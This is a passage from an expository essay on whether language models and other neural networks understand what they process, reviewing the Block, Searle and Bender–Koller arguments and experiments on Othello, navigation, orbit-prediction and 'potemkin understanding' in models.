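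Their most informative step is to silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again, as Coutureau and Killcross's rats did. The words the agent reads stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in its behaviour. But researchers must be able to tell the network's habit pathway from its goal-directed one, and the failed single-layer interventions on GPT-OSS-20B suggest this may be difficult.

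## Arguments that correct answers do not show understanding

Changing an instruction or devaluing an outcome can help show whether a language model has a goal, but not whether it understands what it writes. On the feedback account, a thermostat has a goal even though it does not understand what warmth is. A weather-forecasting program may model the atmosphere well without trying to change the weather.

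People usually speak in order to achieve something, so it is easy to miss the difference between understanding words and using them to pursue a goal. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) distinguishes whether a model's words express an internal state with the same meaning from whether the model plans what the words will achieve. For example, an interpreter who translates a threat understands it without trying to frighten anyone.

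Three well-known thought experiments describe systems that give good answers without understanding them. Such systems would pass the obvious test of understanding, which is to ask questions and mark the answers.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against a more careful version of the idea behind the test, namely that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he meant having any thought or reason at all, so his argument is also relevant to understanding.

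He imagined programmers listing every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might decide what to include by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The argument runs as follows:

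1. If the ability to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence, any machine with that ability is intelligent.
2. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a list could cover them all, and a machine that searched the list would have the ability. The same is true of any other fixed length.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It finds an entry and copies the next line, which gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
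4. The ability is therefore not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Someone might object to the third premise that, by the same reasoning, every computer shows only its programmers' intelligence. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas a programmer thought of every joke the lookup machine makes. He added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. He admitted that he couldn't say much about what richer processing would involve, so the argument shows that the process matters but not which processes are good enough.

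### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Suppose the judge can choose from N sentences at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to every possible sequence of remarks. For k turns, it needs

N + N² + … + Nᵏ

replies, which is close to Nᵏ when N is large. Block considered a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and about 100 sentences in an hour, of which the judge would type 50.

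| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed if N is 1,000 | Replies needed if N is 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | about 10⁶ | about 10³⁰ |
| 6 | about 10¹⁸ | about 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

With the larger choice of sentences, the table has more entries by the judge's sixth remark than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. They could amend the definition so that sensible replies count only if the system avoids this explosive growth. But they would then be conceding his conclusion, because the amended definition sets a condition on the process inside the system.

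This defends the argument as an objection to a definition. The argument is much weaker as a warning about real systems, because nobody will ever encounter the machine it describes. If a system responds sensibly throughout a long conversation on subjects the judge chooses, it can't be reading every reply from a complete table, so its answers are evidence of some more general process.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this into a criterion. A system memorises if its description has to grow as it covers more cases, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them. A multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 10 needs 100 entries, and one for 1 to 100 needs 10,000, but a short procedure for multiplication works for any pair of numbers.

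A program without a complete table of answers can still use other shallow methods. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by searching for words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with tricks of this kind might converse about as well as most people would in a long and boring test. Choi's criterion also implies that a few lines of code can know multiplication. That may be a reasonable use of "know", but most people mean much more than that by "understanding".

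### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the claim, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands. His objection applied to any program, but his example was one by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story.

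Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a Chinese story, questions about it in Chinese, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes out symbols that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument has these steps:

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
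2. A person could follow the program for Chinese, and give the right answers, without understanding any Chinese.
3. If that person doesn't understand Chinese, neither does anything else just because it runs the program.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.
5. Connecting the program to cameras and motors would not help, because they would only add more symbols.

Defenders of the systems reply reject the third step. They accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system, including the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, understands it. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

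But part of a person can use information that the person can't report. For example, people often notice that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say which rule it breaks, even though something in their brains has detected the problem. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether a system inside him understands Chinese. Searle also argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. The two sides disagree about that last claim, so Searle comes close to assuming that the system doesn't understand, even though he accused his critics of assuming that it does.

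Critics who make the robot reply accept the fourth step but deny the fifth. They argue that a program could understand if it controlled a robot that saw, walked and hammered nails. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. The thought experiment again shows what the man inside would not know, but concluding that the robot also understands nothing requires the third step. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore succeeds only if his answer to the systems reply does.

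Searle answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, since people are such machines. He thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that an artificial nervous system enough like ours would have them. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could have them too, and compared it to whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. A chemist can detect photosynthesis in an unfamiliar organism by measuring the sugar it makes. Searle's account lacks a similar test for understanding, because he named no product to measure and his own argument rules out using correct answers.

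Block used a similar example, in which a tiny Chinese speaker inside a robot uses a manual to work out what noises a particular person would make. But he thought some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and suggested that this one lacks intelligence because its states don't affect one another the way our mental states do.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed their argument at how language models learn. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which they call *communicative intents*:

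M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding is working out i from e.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

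The argument behind the story is:

1. Meaning relates language to something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only the form of language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. Such a system therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Searle assumed that the answers were perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a sensitive enough test would expose a system trained only on form. They prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave four wrong answers and one continuation with no answer, and they argued that such sums were beyond any model trained purely on text. The claim about sums failed almost at once. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate, GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, got the arithmetic questions right. The post adds that the examples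 were only illustrations, and that GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, which often contain false statements.

Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise by appealing to inferential role, arguing that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, so no set of examples fixes what the term means. Its meaning depends mainly on how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn much of that from text. The term "perpetual motion machine" also has a meaning, although no such machine can exist.

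This is convincing for abstract words but less so for words for physical things, like "coconut". Two communities could draw all the same inferences about "water" and still be talking about different liquids, if the liquid in their rivers differed chemically. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world, such as the link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill partly agree, since they count reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

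Another reply is that the third premise is false, because people's knowledge of the world shapes what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The best example comes from Bender and Koller themselves, who imagined a model that learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub and then has to run one. They thought this impossible, because the text of a program doesn't include what the program does. But many programs come with tests that state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller answer that developers would have to equip the model to recognise these tests. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that a model predicting the next symbol in a test already has to work out what the program would produce.

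The post also imagines an octopus that has learned from messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to dull. When it comes ashore, A shows it what the ends of each scale look like, and it can then pick out lavender without having been shown that colour. According to the post, it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". This seems the fairest conclusion. Text alone may not teach a system which thing in front of it is a coconut, but it can teach most of what the system needs, so that a few examples supply the rest. Bender and Koller accept that systems which also learn from photographs or interaction might learn meaning, and many current models learn in these ways.

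Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny the second premise. They compare ants whose trail happens to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano with a student, Luke, who has read one false sentence about him. When Luke uses the name, he refers to Peano, because his use traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model receives more than form alone.

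This may show that a model's words refer to things, but not that the model understands them, since the words in a library book also refer. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that even n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences, produce meaningful text. The history may not even be enough for reference. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), the philosopher Saul Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such intentions.

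Researchers disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What would count as evidence

| Argument | Evidence of understanding | Whether researchers can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The right kind of internal process | Partly. They can look for stored replies, but they have no agreed test for a process that is rich enough. |
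| Searle | Causal powers equivalent to the brain's | Not yet, because nobody has identified those powers. |
| Bender and Koller | A link between words and things outside language | Yes, for particular abilities, such as picking out a coconut from several objects. |

Tests of the link between words and things have a limit too. If the claim is only that a system trained on text will fail some test, no number of passed tests can refute it. Measuring how many examples a system needs before it can connect the rest of its vocabulary to the world is more informative. Experiments that look for world models in networks also give evidence about the internal process, since they can show whether a system computes its answers from a model of the subject.

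Block's argument does not settle whether the neurons that play Pong in a dish understand anything. Unlike Block's imagined machine, the cultures don't search a list of replies. But on the simplest explanation of their improvement, misses disrupt the connections between neurons and hits leave those connections unchanged, which is hardly more sophisticated than looking up a sentence. Nothing in the argument suggests that such a process involves any more understanding when living cells carry it out.

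Searle's view seems more favourable to the cultures, because they are made of the right kind of material. He thought that simulating a brain's activity would not produce understanding, and so that a simulated network could not understand its task just by running its program, even if it played as well as living cells. But the Chinese Room contains a living human brain, and that brain doesn't learn to understand Chinese by processing Chinese symbols. A culture that receives pulses encoding a ball's position may be like the man inside the robot, who receives signals from a camera without knowing what they are. Even if living neurons can produce understanding, using them to play a game is not evidence that they understand it.

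Bender and Koller's definition concerns language, so only their requirement of contact with the world applies to the dish. The cultures' activity changed the pulses they received next, which is a kind of contact the octopus lacked while it was only listening. But the one-rule Pong player has this contact too, so contact can at most make it possible to learn what the signals stand for. To test whether a culture had learned this, an experimenter could add new electrodes that signal the ball's position, pair their signals with the old ones for a few positions, and then see whether the culture played correctly when the new electrodes signalled positions she had not paired.

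## Experiments on understanding in neural networks

Correct answers alone don't show understanding, so researchers look for other signs of it. A system that understands a subject should have a usable model of it, apply that model to unfamiliar cases, and give answers that are consistent with one another. Researchers can test for these without first agreeing on what understanding is.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

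In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out which player holds each one takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, and the model was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter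 of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was still 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on a network with random weights were wrong about 26% of the time. To test whether the network used this information about the board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per position without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have encountered in its training games.

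These probes were fairly complex, and simpler linear ones had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a fixed pattern to the activity was enough to change a disc's recorded owner. By Harding's conditions, this is good evidence of a representation, because the activity carries information about the board, the network uses that information, and when the represented board is false, the network makes the mistakes one would expect.

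But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often settles on the right moves before the layer where the full board first appears. Editing the board still changes its moves at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and some quicker method.

### One rule or many

The network seems to have learned much of the rule about trapped discs in pieces, whereas a programmer could write it once and apply it to every square in every direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that responds when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The unit then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards showing them as that player's. This is often right, but not if the move trapped discs in some other direction.

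Singh and colleagues tried to describe each of the 2,048 units in one layer with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of them, the description accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the unit's activity. The researchers then silenced the units that matched one particular pattern of discs. For squares away from the centre, the predicted probability of the move fell almost to zero in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The units matter, but the network usually still predicted the move without them, so it must have other ways of reaching that prediction.

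A large enough set of narrow rules can still cover the whole game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cautiously concludes that the network must have internalised some regularities in the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, add that probes can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and playing out of turn.

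A harder test is to ask for two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, the models made illegal single moves less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rate was 2.8% to 6.2% when they had to produce two moves. If each of the two moves were only as likely to be illegal as a single move, the error rate would be below 0.2%.

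Yuan and Søgaard also matched the internal activity of different models with up to 99% accuracy, without telling the matching program which states corresponded. They consider this stronger evidence that the models learn the board's layout, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller. But the match mainly shows that the models organise the game in similar ways. Models trained on the same lists of moves might do so whether or not their internal activity resembles a board.

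A chess network may be reliable in most strange positions and still fail in some that a deliberate search can find. Two studies that seem to disagree about whether such networks learn general rules can therefore both be right. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and 95.96% of the time in Horde, where one side has far more pawns than usual. Some of its illegal moves followed the piece's normal pattern of movement but exposed the king to check. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of moves that would make chess networks fail. Networks that had seemed sound failed much more often after a random opening of 10 to 30 moves per player, and the paper concludes that they had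 not captured the true rules.

### Directions without a coherent map

Even a perfect record of legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

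They therefore proposed two tests of longer continuations. In the *compression* test, two sequences lead to the same situation, so the system should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the sequences lead to different situations, so the system should identify continuations that are possible after only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes as lists of compass directions on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. In the last test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, and the network had to complete the route from there.

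| Result | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of real differences recognised) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
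| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |

In ordinary use, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but about a third of trips failed when each turn carried a 1% chance of a detour. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, and at that length, detours would affect about a third of trips. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected trips fail.

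The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the directions required it. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random errors by a system with the right map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

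Yet this same network handled detours well, with 97% of its routes valid even when half its turns were replaced at random. Its compression score of 50% may make it look worse than it was, because a pair of routes failed if even one of 30 sampled continuations was acceptable after one route but not the other. A system can evidently navigate well with a model that contains many local contradictions. How much those contradictions matter depends on what the system is used for.

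Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored 98% for compression, while the one they trained on championship games scored 0%. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the championship network's moves with other legal moves, only 5% of its games remained legal. Expert games, like shortest routes, seldom show what happens after an odd move, so a network can learn to continue them without learning how the rest of the game works.

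### From predicting orbits to explaining them

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for falling apples and tides:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, after which its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

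They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. A student who knew Newton's law would need few examples, but the network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions in each of five random samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses and positions and copied its answers from the most similar known cases.

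Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the same network made all the predictions, and the samples differed only by chance, so the formulas may show only what the search returns when no simple law fits. The result is good evidence that the network wasn't applying Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it was applying five other laws.

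The same study tested Othello networks by giving them small sets of examples in which every board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that uses the state of the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a trained *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. It seems to have learned the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves, but not all of the others.

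However, training on moves helped with other questions about the board. When the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The pretrained transformer had therefore learned something about the board that it could use for a new task, even though it failed the stricter test.

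*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, so the network had to learn which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

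When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its activity (R² ≈ 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only two past positions, probes read the force better (0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The reason for the difference is that, over a short interval Δt,

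next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network that can use only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse in the usual way, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration. But the equation also makes the probe's success less surprising, because if a layer contains the two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, addition and subtraction give the acceleration, which equals the force in these simulations. Every simulated star also had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Researchers could test whether it understood more by changing the star's mass or adding a second star, and seeing whether it needed only a few examples to adapt.

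The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, and its ellipses were a true and compact description of the orbits, so it arguably understood something. But it had no way to work out what would happen if the forces changed, which is what Newton's explanation adds to Kepler's.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could state Newton's law still had to recognise that it applied.

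### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between stating an idea and using it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades built to look like prosperous settlements.

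Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. They define a *keystone* as a smallest set of questions that only a person with the right understanding could answer correctly. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, which they call *potemkin understanding*.

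They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly:

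| Task | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The figures for judging examples are double the actual error rates, so that guessing would score 1. An average of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

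The main weakness is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Many students can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan. If people who gave correct definitions also failed 40% of the editing tasks, the models' failures would look ordinary. Giving people the same tasks would settle this. Some of the answers counted as correct are also open to dispute, because the examples of psychological bias came from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had to judge which posts showed a bias.

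Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the failures reflect incoherent concepts, not just wrong ones. GPT-4o's failed rhyme fits that description, but it could also have been a slip in writing, like a typo that the writer notices on rereading. Letting a model check and revise its work is one way to distinguish the two. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was the best at judging examples but tied for worst at editing them, so reasoning first didn't reliably solve the problem.

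All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the rates are a poor guide to how often today's models fail in this way. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. To infer understanding from a new model's exam results, one still needs evidence that its mistakes resemble human ones.

### Degrees of understanding inside a network

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a graded account, based on what researchers find inside a network. They distinguish three levels:

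- *Conceptual understanding* requires an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, such as descriptions of one bridge in several languages.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires the network to connect such features into facts and to keep track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that unifies many facts which the network would otherwise have to store separately.

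The Othello network is a good candidate for state-of-the-world understanding, since it updates its record of the board after each move and uses that record to predict the next move. The case for principled understanding is weaker, because many of the network's units apply to only a few squares.

A clearer case of principled understanding comes from small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Such a network may first memorise the sums in its training data and fail on all others. Much later in training, it develops a general method based on rotation and starts to get the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. They can describe the method mathematically and check that the network depends on it.

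Beckmann and Queloz also point out that networks, unlike people, often use several different mechanisms in parallel. This fits the Othello network, which uses both its board and a quicker method late in the game. Finding a principled mechanism is therefore not enough to show understanding, since memorised answers or shortcuts may produce most of the network's answers. Researchers have to disable each mechanism in turn and test the network on problems where the mechanisms would give different answers.

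This account is useful because it replaces one vague question with several that experiments can address. It won't persuade someone who agrees with Searle, since his objection applies to any program, including one that contains a compact mechanism.

### A proof that nobody had written

Unsolved mathematical conjectures can be used to test a language model because it could not have copied the proofs. If a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades, and writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

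The model can't have found this proof in its training data, because no proof existed. That rules out the simplest way to explain away a good answer. The model would have learned definitions, techniques and earlier results from other people's work, as mathematicians do, but nobody had combined them to solve the problem.

Blind trial and error is also an implausible explanation, even with a computer to reject every failed attempt. A 100-step proof with ten options at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Something must have steered the model towards steps that were likely to work, so such a proof would be much stronger evidence of usable mathematical knowledge than a correct definition or a legal move in Othello.

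It wouldn't show what form that knowledge takes. The model might have a compact grasp of why the conjecture is true, or thousands of narrower habits about which technique tends to help with which kind of problem. The Othello network shows how much a collection of narrow rules can accomplish, and human experts rely on such habits too. The computer check can't distinguish between these possibilities because it tests only the proof, and would accept the same lines if someone had typed them by accident.

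The number of attempts also matters, because a system that proves one conjecture after failing at a thousand similar ones is less reliable than it would appear from that success alone. If several models worked together, or used other programs to search and check, the knowledge may belong to the combination rather than to any single network.

If a human mathematician wrote such a proof, it would be strong evidence of understanding. Anyone who could write it could almost certainly also say which step fails without a particular assumption, adapt the argument to a related problem, and spot a subtle error in an altered copy. Researchers can give the model unpublished variations of these same tasks. They could also look inside the model for activity that corresponds to the proof's central idea, and test whether changing that activity alters the model's answers on all of these tasks or only some.
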